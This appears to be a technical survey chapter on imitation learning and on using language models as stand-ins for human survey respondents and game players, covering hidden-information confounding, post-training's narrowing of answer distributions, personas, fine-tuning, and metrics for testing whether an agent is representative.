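The types can also encode luck. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies a common way of learning types without labels. During training, an encoder network summarises a driver's whole recorded run as a type, and the policy learns to reproduce the run from that type. In use, the rest of the run hasn't happened yet, so the agent draws a type at random from the distribution seen in training.

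A traffic light that is red half the time illustrates the danger. Suppose drivers obey it except when distracted, which is 2 per cent of the time. The encoder could record in the type whether the driver was paying attention. The policy would then use the light, and a randomly drawn type would make it disobey 2 per cent of the time, as people do. But the encoder could also record whether the driver went or stopped. The policy could then reproduce every training run perfectly by following the type and ignoring the light. With a randomly drawn type, it would disobey the light half the time.

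The leak can be hard to spot. A car's position nine seconds later can reflect where the driver wanted to go, but a position just short of the junction also reflects the light staying red. Petitbois and colleagues' vectors can encode such details too, because each belongs to a single run. When they added random disturbances to movement in the 12-route maze, the distance between the agent's route frequencies and people's rose from 0.26 to 0.73, and the success rate fell from 100 to 63 per cent. Sharing each vector among similar runs raised the success rate to 74 per cent but did not bring the route frequencies any closer to people's.

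Igl and colleagues' remedy, Robust Type Conditioning, draws some of the types at random during training. No recorded run corresponds to a random type, so the feedback comes from a second network trained to tell the agent's driving from people's. The policy can't distinguish random types from inferred ones. If it follows a type that amounts to "the light is green" when the light is red, the second network classifies its driving as unlike a person's. The policy can still safely use the type for choices that are up to the driver.

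The test used 487,000 nine-second segments of real traffic. The table's mismatch columns give the Jensen–Shannon divergence from human driving, in thousandths. Zero means the distributions are identical.

| Policy | Segments with a collision | Error of the closest of 16 runs | Mismatch in turns taken | Mismatch in distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 1.2% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
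| No types | 5.4% | 1.34 m | 1.32 | 3.81 |
| Hand-made types (planned lanes) | 6.4% | 1.40 m | 0.97 | 6.44 |
| Inferred types, no remedy | 35.1% | 1.12 m | 1.76 | 2.54 |
| Inferred types with remedy, continuous | 4.2% | 1.15 m | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| Inferred types with remedy, discrete | 4.2% | 1.12 m | 0.89 | 2.56 |

The third policy collided thirty times as often as the recorded drivers. Yet it matched their distances travelled better than the policy without types, and one of its 16 attempts usually came close to what the driver did. It probably stopped and started about as often as people do, but at the wrong moments. With the remedy, the policies kept most of this realism and collided slightly less often than the policy without types, though still more than three times as often as people. For most of the policies, the mismatch in turns varied a lot between training runs, so small differences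 in that column mean little.

Hand-made types avoid the leak if their designer leaves out anything that depends on chance, but they capture only what the designer thought of. The planned lanes improved the match in turns but not in driving style. If the records identify people, a builder could also infer a driver's type from that driver's trips on other days, which contain no information about today's traffic lights.

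Igl and colleagues' agents also draw their types without regard to the situation. Real drivers change their plans when they see a queue, and players change strategy as a game unfolds. The remedy matches the overall mix of behaviour, and the researchers leave matching the mix in each situation to future work.

### Imitating people who knew more

All these methods assume that the policy can observe whatever the demonstrators were reacting to, but often it can't. Suppose support workers check a tracking screen that the records omit. In 60 per cent of cases the screen shows that the parcel is lost, and they announce a refund. In the rest it shows that the parcel will arrive tomorrow, and they tell the customer so. A policy trained on the conversations gives these answers 60 and 40 per cent of the time, as confidently as the workers did. It matches their frequencies exactly, but it can't tell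 which parcels are lost, so its answer is wrong in 48 per cent of cases.

The blog post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* explains why. If x is what the policy sees and z is the missing fact, the policy learns

p(action | x) = the sum over all z of p(z | x) × p(action | x, z)

Sampling an action from this distribution is equivalent to guessing z and then acting as if one had observed it. The policy does not ask the customer or look for the screen, because the workers already knew the answer and had no need to. The post connects this to the invented facts in language models' answers, and notes that a builder who forgets to supply a relevant fact gets no warning.

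A policy can also have more information than the demonstrators, in which case it will copy their questions even when it doesn't need to ask them, and then ignore the answers. Differences in ability have similar effects. If people use a calculator only when mental arithmetic fails them, a policy that is worse at arithmetic will copy how often they use it, and so will use it too rarely.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a case where guessing at each step makes the student much slower. A teacher walks straight to a goal at one end of a corridor. The student can see only one square in each direction, so it learns to step left or right with equal probability. If the ends are 10 squares away, the student takes 81 steps on average to come within sight of either one, compared with nine if it picked a direction and kept to it.

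### When an agent's guesses become evidence

History helped with the earlier drivers, but here it can make things worse by leading the policy to infer the missing fact wrongly. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who slow down because a forecast warned of ice. In their recordings, high speed is good evidence of a dry road. A policy that has learned this but doesn't receive the forecast may start fast by chance, then take its own speed as evidence that there is no ice.

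*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. Its example is a machine with five levers, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best lever pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. An imitator doesn't know which lever is best, so it starts by giving each a 20 per cent probability of being the best. The table compares the correct probability for a lever the imitator has just pulled with the probability it reaches if it mistakes its own pull for the expert's.

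| Treatment of the imitator's own pull | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| As if the expert had made it | 82% | 33% |
| As no evidence about the levers | 43% | 8% |

In the first row, a pull that loses still doubles the odds in favour of that lever over any other, because a pull by the expert multiplies them by six and a loss divides them by only three. The imitator can therefore keep losing on a lever indefinitely and become more confident in it with every pull. In two of the three such runs that Ortega and colleagues show, it ended up on a wrong lever. In all three runs with the correct treatment, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end.

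Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found that an imitator could still be repeating its first random choice after 2,000 pulls. A slight change in how noisy the expert or the feedback was could turn failure into success, so a builder can't infer much from one successful test. On the paper's simulated movement tasks, behaviour cloning did worse with history than without it.

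The same problem arises when a language model writes part of a conversation. Its own words stay in the text, and it makes later predictions as if an informed person had written them. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that names the wrong author and then continues from that claim. The paper also describes a model of a trader who profits from private information. Every trade in the records made a profit, so the simulated trader picks trades at random and expects to profit from all of them. Ortega and colleagues point out that conditioning on an outcome involves the same mistake. Setting the commuter's target at 20 minutes in effect conditions the policy on the roads being clear.

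Conditioning on the agent's history worked for the cautious and aggressive drivers because the missing fact was about the driver. Nothing outside the agent determines which driver it is imitating, so its earlier choices can. Whether the road is icy, however, does not depend on the agent's speed. If we applied the correction for self-delusion to the driver's type as well, yielding would no longer make the agent more likely to yield again, every choice would return to 50–50, and we would be back at 2 per cent. Before choosing a treatment, a builder has to know whether people acted as they did because of who they were or what they knew. A type drawn once per run can represent the differences between people, and the agent can then treat its own actions as no evidence about the world.

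### Fixes and what they require

The most direct fix is to give the policy the same information the demonstrators had. In *RAIL* (2026), students with less information than their teachers failed under four standard imitation methods, but all four matched or came close to the teachers once the information was equivalent. Those were simulations in which everything the teacher saw was known. Human demonstrators bring memories, hunches and overheard remarks that no one can list in full. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for whether imitation is feasible when some of the demonstrator's information is missing, but the builder has to supply a diagram of what influences what.

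It also matters whether the demonstrators knew the missing fact. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates facts that the expert could see from disturbances that nobody saw. History can help recover what the expert saw, but the unseen disturbances create misleading correlations in the records.

Ortega and colleagues propose letting the agent act during training while an expert, who knows the hidden fact, states at each step what they would have done. The agent's own action goes into the history, and the expert's answer is the training signal. An older method called DAgger works similarly. Both methods need an expert who is available to answer. Recordings can't replace the expert, because once the agent departs from a recorded run, the recording no longer shows what would have followed. Switching to another run that starts with the agent's action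 doesn't solve this, since the hidden fact may have been different in that run. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

Vuorio and colleagues use access to the environment instead of the expert's answers. Their agent first explores, and a model learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds. Because the exploring agent never knew the fact, its actions cannot reveal it. The model then labels the expert's recordings with the fact it infers, and the policy learns to act on those labels. This method clearly beat behaviour cloning on three simulated control tasks and matched DAgger on two of them. However, the experts were trained programs that produced unlimited demonstrations, and the hidden fact stayed fixed throughout each run, whereas a real road can be icy in one place and dry in the next. Vuorio and colleagues also prove that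 recordings alone can suffice, but only if they are infinitely long and every situation and action in them keeps recurring.

None of this teaches an agent to look for information it lacks. In the corridor, the teacher always walks towards the goal, so a student that correctly avoids treating its own steps as evidence still wanders at random until it sees an end. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* suggests reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for asking when asking helps, but warns that a flawed reward can teach it worse things. The post's preferred compromise is a penalty that is small for corrections to confidence and large for every other departure from the demonstrators, though it leaves open how to build one.

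A builder can instead take information away from the demonstrators. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) recommends this for robot manipulation and video games. Demonstrators who know less about the task have to explore, and the policy learns to explore from them. For a representative agent, though, hiding information changes the behaviour the agent is supposed to represent. Support workers without a tracking screen would ask customers many more questions than real workers do. Their records would suit an agent that also lacks the screen, but they would be poor evidence of how the company normally treats its customers.

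## Using language models to stand in for people

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human subjects. They describe a person in the prompt, ask the model to answer a survey question or play a game as that person would, and treat each reply as one draw from the population. For a base model, which has only learned to predict text, this is roughly plain sampling from an imitation policy. But most researchers use chat models, and the training that turns a base model into a chat model changes its probabilities.

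### What post-training does to the probabilities

Developers call this further training post-training. It usually starts with supervised instruction tuning on examples of requests and good replies. Later stages raise the probability of replies that human raters or automatic checks score highly. In a common form of this later training, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(score/β), rescaled so that the answers sum to 1

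where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old probabilities. Suppose 60 per cent of people agree with a statement, 40 per cent disagree, and a base model has learned this split exactly. If "agree" scores one point higher and β is 0.25, the odds of agreeing rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 82 to 1, or 98.8 per cent. Plain sampling is still faithful to the model, but the model no longer matches the people.

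Some of this narrowing comes from the raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a typicality bias, in which raters tend to prefer replies that have a higher probability under a base model, even among equally correct ones. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of a reply's probability, training raises every probability to a power, which has the same effect on a single answer as lowering the temperature. Sampling at a higher temperature would undo this effect.

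Temperature never changes which option is the most probable, but a preference for particular content can. If "disagree" had scored one point higher in the example, the probability of agreeing would have fallen to 2.7 per cent, and no temperature could have brought it back above 50 per cent.

### Base and post-trained models compared

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models a distribution, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and asked for one draw from it. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls at temperature 1. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls.

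They then compared base models with their post-trained versions on five such distributions. The table gives the total variation distance, the share of probability that must be moved to turn the model's distribution into the requested one.

| Model family | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For OLMo 2, whose developers released every intermediate version, the distance grew at each stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. More training alone does not explain this increase, because a version of Qwen 2.5 trained further on code, without instruction tuning, did slightly better than its base model.

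*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with human distributions rather than stated ones, using 59 questions from an American survey on economic opinions. Three base models and their post-trained versions answered in free text, as if in an interview, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. The base models' answers were closer to people's in every comparison. Their average distance from the human distributions was 0.25 to 0.27, against 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained models, even though the researchers had raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

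By this measure, the base models were still barely better than splitting the answers equally among the options, which would have given a distance of 0.27. They did better on the Wasserstein distance, which penalises a near miss less than a distant one.

Post-training can also help. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers and compared 13 pairs of base and post-trained models. Where people mostly agreed, post-training improved the score by up to 40 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting an equal split between the answers. The benefit shrank as people disagreed more, and disappeared at about 80 per cent of the maximum entropy, which is roughly a 76–24 split on a yes-or-no question. The comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training, however, because the researchers read the base models' probabilities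 directly but asked the post-trained models to state a distribution in words.

Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that it is unknown whether the same trade-off holds for the strongest models, because developers do not release base versions of them.

### Right effects, too little spread

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine experiments from operations management with 11 post-trained models in place of the human participants. In one, a manager orders stock before knowing demand. People order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and nine of the 11 models did both. The best models reproduced the original findings in seven of the nine experiments. They did worst when participants had to draw conclusions from each other's behaviour, as when a customer judges a product by the length of the queue.

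The distributions matched much less well. In the stock-ordering experiment, people's orders for the high-profit product covered a wide range, while even the strong models chose from only a few quantities. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70 per cent of the distance from human behaviour in four of the nine experiments. The prompts may have contributed to the mismatch, because they gave every simulated participant the same role and told it to maximise profit, without describing how real participants differ.

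A simulation can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not another. It may correctly predict whether a change in contract terms raises or lowers orders. But a company that wants to know how often it will run out of stock needs the whole range of orders, including the unusual ones.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. Hundreds of players on a network chose each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours. The researchers tried nine open models and continued with a Llama 4 model, whose overall level of cooperation was closest to people's. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, across players, of the share of rounds in which each player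 cooperated.

| Network | People, average | People, spread | Agents, average | Agents, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled each round | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 |
| Uneven network, neighbours reshuffled | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

The agents came close to the human spread only on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. Players there had between 2 and 16 neighbours, so the agents may have differed mainly because they faced different situations. People differed about as much on the grid, where everyone had a similar position, as they did on the uneven network.

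### When a higher temperature helps

In a word-association test, people read a cue and give the first word that comes to mind. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, compared the answers of 100 people to each of 490 cues with 100 answers from each of three models. For the cue "beach", 47 per cent of people said "sand". Mistral gave that answer 49 per cent of the time, Llama 31 per cent and Qwen every time.

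The typicality score in the table is higher when a model's answers are ones that many people gave.

| Source | Distinct answers per cue, T = 1 | Distinct answers per cue, T = 2 | Typicality, T = 1 | Typicality, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | n/a | 1.67 | n/a |
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 33.8 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 27.5 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

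Raising the temperature to 2 brought Mistral close to the human number of distinct answers, but many of the added answers were ones that few or no people gave. Temperature only rescales the model's probabilities, so raising it works well if the missing human answers are the model's next most probable, and badly if the model ranks words people are unlikely to give above them.

For Qwen, the temperature hardly mattered because nearly all the probability was on one answer. Jang and colleagues measured this problem in GPT-4o. On some of their tasks, the top answer's log-probability was 14 natural-log units above the second's. At temperature 1, the second answer would appear about once in 1.2 million draws, and at temperature 2, the highest the service allows, about once in 1,100. A 70–30 split between the two would need a temperature of nearly 17, which would also make any lower-ranked answers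 common.

Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, found the same concentration in Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model and human participants to rate people's ability from 1 to 5, based on sentences containing "even" or "only". The model gave a 5 for every "only" sentence in every run, while the participants' ratings averaged 4.31. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, the model's ratings stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2.

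Even when temperature produces the right split of answers, it may produce the wrong kind of variety. It makes each agent less consistent, whereas much human variety consists of lasting differences between people. Suppose every agent in the cooperation game cooperates independently with the same probability in each of 50 rounds. Their cooperation rates would still differ by chance, but the standard deviation would be at most 0.071, when the probability is one half. The agents on the fixed grid had a standard deviation of 0.069, about what identical agents could produce, while people had 0.170. Changing a temperature shared by all agents could not close that gap, because the agents would remain identical. The limit is only approximate, since real agents also react to their neighbours. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues gave each agent a different random temperature, the standard deviation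 stayed about the same.

Temperature and truncation settings are still worth tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that tuning them brought the distribution of simulated decisions closer to people's more reliably than asking the model to explain its reasoning first. Asking for reasoning mostly changed the average decision and had little effect on the spread. In many experiments, the simulated participants whose reasoning justified repeating the same decision every round matched people worst.

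### Mixing settings and personas

If identical agents are the problem, a builder can vary them. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, post-training and prompt wording, all with Qwen 2.5 models. In the main game, four players each choose how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot, which benefits the group but costs the contributor.

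| Population | Relative spread of choices |
|---|---|
| One combination of settings | 0.109 |
| Several combinations pooled | 0.179 |
| People | 0.200 |

Pooling closed about three quarters of the gap, but matching the spread of people's choices doesn't mean the agents differ for the same reasons people do. A small model may choose differently from a large one because it misunderstands the game. The agents also changed differently from people during play, with people's contributions falling by 0.91 tokens per round while the agents' average contribution rose at every model size.

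Deliberately adding noise has the same weakness. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of their agents with players that cooperated at random half the time. If the other agents behaved as before, this would raise the spread on the fixed grid from 0.069 to only about 0.11. The random players made round-to-round changes in cooperation on the fixed networks more like those among people, but the agents still responded to their neighbours differently from people.

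Personas seem to be a better source of variety because they describe differences between real people, but the model may turn each persona into a stereotype. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other agree with a statement. If the model makes every member of the first group agree and every member of the second disagree, the overall level of agreement is still correct, at 50 per cent. But the difference between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 100, and all disagreement within each group disappears.

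Grief-Albert and colleagues measured this exaggeration with personas defined by politics, income or religion. Post-trained models made the differences between groups about twice as large as they were among people. Base models shrank the differences to about 70 per cent of their real size, but were better at reproducing which groups resembled each other.

Jang and colleagues tested 100 personas built from real combinations of race, sex, age, education, income and party. When they asked GPT-4o the same question 50 times with the same persona, it gave the same answer every time for 57 per cent of the persona–question pairs. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question between calls reduced the error against the human survey by 21 per cent. This change is easy to make, but the added variety comes from the model's sensitivity to wording, so it won't necessarily appear in the personas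 whose human counterparts disagree most.

More personas do not always help. In the cooperation game, using three personas left the results about the same. In *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026) asked three commercial models to list animals while playing 30 occupations, at eight temperatures from 0 to 1. Some settings matched people on one measure, such as how far each animal was in meaning from the one before, but none matched on all three. Hu and colleagues found that five leading models predicted answers less well for specific groups than for the whole population, with the largest drop for groups defined by religious practice. They chose questions on which groups differ, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

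### Grounding agents in data about people

A builder can also replace the model's assumptions about a group with records of what its members do. Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026), in *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, simulated daily life in Philadelphia with and without such records. One set of agents received demographic profiles from the census bureau's household survey and daily routines from a national time-use survey. Without this data, agents simulating employed adults, the example group, spent much of the day on biological needs and almost never worked.

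| Comparison with people | Ungrounded | Grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with activities on a normal day | 0.528 | 0.912 |
| Correlation with activities in a heatwave | 0.349 | 0.836 |
| Size of the change in behaviour, relative to people's | 20.6% | 46.4% |

The first row mainly shows that the agents kept to the routines they were given, because the comparison data came from the same kind of survey. The second row is a stronger test because its data came from a separate survey, during a heatwave in July 2024, that the researchers had not used to build the agents. But an agent that ignored the heat and followed its normal routine could also score well, since most people still sleep at night and work during the day. The last row isolates the response to the heat. The grounded agents changed their behaviour less than half as much as people did.

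All three measures compare group averages, so they do not show whether agents differ from one another as people do. More detailed information about each person may help agents reproduce those differences. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, who gave agents the transcripts of two-hour interviews with the people the agents were to represent. The agents reproduced those people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Few builders can interview a person for every agent, and the transcripts describe only people who agreed to be interviewed.

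### Fine-tuning on human answers

Training the model further on people's answers could in principle restore what post-training removed, but the result depends on what the training rewards. Ziaei used answers from 12 countries to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each prompt described a respondent in about 60 words, including age, religion and general outlook. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so 1 means the two are equal.

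| Model | Exact answers correct | Spread relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning (Tulu 3) | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| The same, then trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |

These figures come from greedy decoding, which should narrow the spread even with a perfect policy, because it gives everyone with the same description the same answer. Ziaei estimates that the best possible single guess for each description would keep a spread of about 0.31, so a value of 0.50 is not in itself a fault. Sampling from the last model at temperature 1 gives stronger evidence of a fault, because it changed only 3.7 per cent of the answers and raised the spread to just 0.51. The model put nearly all its probability on one answer, even for people whose answers the description could not determine.

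The loss of spread also varied by country. After survey training, the model kept 70 to 87 per cent of the human spread in five Western countries, but 16 per cent in Ethiopia and 11 per cent in Nigeria. Both figures are well below what the best single guess would keep on average, so the model was probably ignoring differences in the descriptions. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. The average human answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

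The last model had learned from pairs of answers in which one was right for the respondent and the other wrong. Ziaei also trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding each answer according to how common it was among people in that country. A model maximises this reward by always giving the most common answer, for the same reason that greedy decoding scores highest on prediction accuracy, so the training does not restore the human distribution, even though it might seem likely to. The spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21 of the human level.

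Ordinary supervised training has no such bias in its objective, since the logarithmic loss is lowest when the model reproduces the human split. With the same small model, supervised training raised accuracy from 38.4 to 52.9 per cent and lowered the greedy spread only from 0.73 to 0.68. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that supervised training can raise or lower variety towards its target, depending on the model and the data. Ziaei also reports that Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies were 26 per cent closer to the human distributions than those of its base model.

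Such training may still not carry over well to new tasks. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Centaur improved on its base model and kept the base model's strength on questions that divide people. But it scored only 8.5 out of 100 overall, while the ordinary post-trained Llama scored 16.6 and did better on questions with broad agreement.

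### Asking for the distribution

A chat model can often describe a wider range of answers than it produces. Verbalized sampling uses this ability by having the builder ask for several possible answers with a probability for each, then draw one at random according to those probabilities. An example prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. If the model's output gives a 60 per cent share of customers who would accept an offer and 40 per cent who would refuse, the software can reproduce that split, even if the model would answer "accept" every time when playing a customer.

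Jang and colleagues tested two ways of using a language model to predict how people answered 100 American survey questions. Asking once for the distribution of answers gave a distance of 0.22 from the human results, while pooling the answers of 100 personas gave 0.46. Asking for the distribution was still more accurate when the personas were chosen to match the survey's actual respondents. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found stated distributions more accurate in most cases, across nine kinds of task including economic games.

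Post-training usually helps a model estimate people's answers. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, the post-trained 32-billion-parameter OLMo model had a distance of 0.43 when it played respondents and 0.19 when it estimated their answers, while its base model scored 0.27 and 0.22. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested, reached 0.14 when estimating. A builder who needs only the share of people who give each answer is therefore better off asking a strong chat model, while a base model may be better for producing the varied words of individual people.

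The evidence that verbalized sampling increases variety in general is weaker. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking for every possible answer. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 87 per cent of the valid answers when it also had to state probabilities and 93 per cent when it did not. A smaller Llama model covered about one percentage point more when it had to state probabilities. The test did not measure whether the probabilities were right.

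Stated probabilities can also be wrong in ways that the builder cannot detect without human data. Ziaei tried the method with GPT-4o on the question about wife-beating, for which the model had otherwise given the same answer for everyone. The method restored some variation in the answers but lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. Any agent that reproduces disagreement inevitably loses some accuracy.

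Another difficulty is that separate draws for each of ten questions can get every share right and still, as with the cyclists, give individuals combinations of views that hardly anyone holds. The builder could instead ask the model for types of people and their shares, and keep one type for the whole run, but the stereotypes may then return. Listing probabilities before each action is also inconvenient for an agent that has to act hundreds of times. *Sample What You Say* (2026) proposes training models so that their own draws follow the distributions they state, which would remove the need for a separate random number generator. The draws would still be only as representative as the model's description of people.

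## Testing whether an agent is representative

If people choose among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an agent that always takes the first action matches a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time. An agent that samples actions with those same probabilities matches 46 per cent of the time. Builders often report the first figure, top-choice accuracy, which favours the less representative agent, as in the 60–40 example.

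### Scoring the policy's probabilities

Two other scores use the probability the policy gave to the action the person took. One is the average of those probabilities, which Siu and Istead call expected accuracy. The other is log loss, the average surprisal of the people's actions. The table shows how four policies score on decisions where people chose three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

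| Policy's probabilities | Top-choice accuracy | Average probability of the person's action | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (exact) | 60% | 46% | 1.30 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 60% | 36% | 1.49 |
| 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | 60% | 57% | 1.75 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 60% | 60% | infinite |

Top-choice accuracy can't distinguish the four policies. The average probability is highest for the policy that ignores 40 per cent of what people do, so it also favours overconfidence. UniMaia-Aux, the chess model that beat UniMaia on this average but lost on top-choice accuracy, may have more accurate probabilities or merely more confident ones. Log loss would help to settle which, because it is the only one of these measures on which the exact policy does best. Even the exact policy scores 1.30 bits here, which is the entropy of the people's choices. Nobody knows that entropy for real data, so log loss can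 rank policies but can't provide a score that a representative policy should reach.

All three scores measure the policy alone, without the decoding rule. A builder computes them by giving the policy the histories from recorded human runs and reading its probabilities, without choosing any actions. A greedy agent and a sampling agent built on the same policy therefore get the same log loss, and neither is tested in situations that its own actions led to. A builder can instead compute log loss after applying temperature or truncation. The loss is then infinite if the decoding rule excludes even one action that a person took, which exposes the problem, but the test still covers only single decisions in situations that people reached.

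### A procedure for the whole agent

Testing the agent's behaviour starts with a written statement of what it should represent, such as the share of customers who get a refund or how much clerks vary in the number of forms they skip. The choice of what to represent affects the result. For chess players rated 2900 to 3000, Carlson found that Matilda reduced log loss by 11.9 per cent when every decision counted equally. The reduction was 7.0 per cent when averaged over players with the extremes left out, because it was larger for people who played more games.

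The builder then holds out every run from some demonstrators for testing. If one person's runs appear in both training and test data, a policy that has memorised that person's habits will look better than it is. Carlson kept 10 per cent of players out of training. The builder also checks that the demonstrators are people. Among the raw decisions from accounts rated above 3000, between 76 and 98 per cent came from declared chess programs or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules.

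Next, the tester runs the agent in its environment with the decoding rule it will use when deployed. The results can depend on who else is in the environment. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested SMART, a driving policy that imitates people, in two kinds of simulated traffic. Its off-road rate was 1.1 per cent when it drove one car among recorded traffic and 53.5 per cent when copies of it controlled all the traffic. Some of that gap may come from counting different vehicles, but the first test alone would not have revealed the problem.

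The builder compares the agent with held-out people on how often each action occurs, what whole runs look like, and how much individuals differ. Measuring individual differences requires several runs from each real person and each simulated person. Splitting the held-out people into two groups and comparing the groups shows how large a difference to expect when both sides are human.

A performance score cannot replace these comparisons. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained an agent by self-play, with no human data. It reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 96.7 per cent of tests, compared with 65.4 per cent for SMART, yet it could drive aggressively and squeeze through narrow gaps.

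The builder varies the decoding only after that, keeping the policy fixed. If a different temperature brings the statistics closer to people's, decoding was part of the problem. If the statistics hardly change, the policy or its conditioning is the likelier cause. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) reports little change when language models stood in for the users of a website. Cutting the nucleus threshold to 0.2 made no significant difference to where the models clicked, and a higher temperature mainly varied the wording of their open-ended answers. Settings chosen on one group of held-out people need a final check on another group.

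### The surprisal test

A builder can also use the policy to measure whole runs. The surprisal test compares the surprisal per step of the agent's runs with that of the held-out human runs. It computes both from the same policy's original probabilities, before any temperature or truncation.

The clerk who checks each form with probability 0.9 averages 0.469 bits of surprisal per form. A greedy agent scores 0.152 on every batch and an agent at temperature 1/2 averages 0.19, so both fail the test. Plain sampling can also fail. GPT-2's samples were more surprising than human text, and because the decoding was sound, the gap suggests a problem with the policy.

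The agent's runs and the human runs must be similar in length and difficulty. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured the surprisal of real text under four small open models. Surprisal fell as the models received more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, and was higher for poems than for web pages. Even a perfect agent could therefore fail the test if its runs were shorter than the human runs or its cases were harder.

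Scheibner and colleagues also compared the surprisal of each real token with the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. If the probabilities are right, the two should be equal on average. The averages were close for three of the models when the preceding text was long, but Qwen3 8B's entropy was consistently too low, a sign of overconfidence. Its log loss was about as good as the others', so the problem would not have been visible from log loss alone.

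Scheibner and colleagues point out that agreement between entropy and surprisal doesn't show that a model is good. If a policy gives each of three actions a probability of one third, its entropy is 1.58 bits, and so is the surprisal of any action a person takes.

The test must look for unusually low surprisal as well as high. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles could give higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which have less texture and are easier to predict. An alarm for improbable inputs would miss the house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues then proposed testing for typicality, which flags an input if its probability is unusually high or low. Similarly, a monitor that looks only for improbable behaviour will miss an agent stuck in a loop, because its repeated actions are easy to predict.

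Even a two-sided test can pass very odd behaviour, just as 100 heads in a row from a fair coin counts as typical. If drivers at a junction turn left and right equally often, an agent that turns left 100 times in a row gets the same score as every driver.

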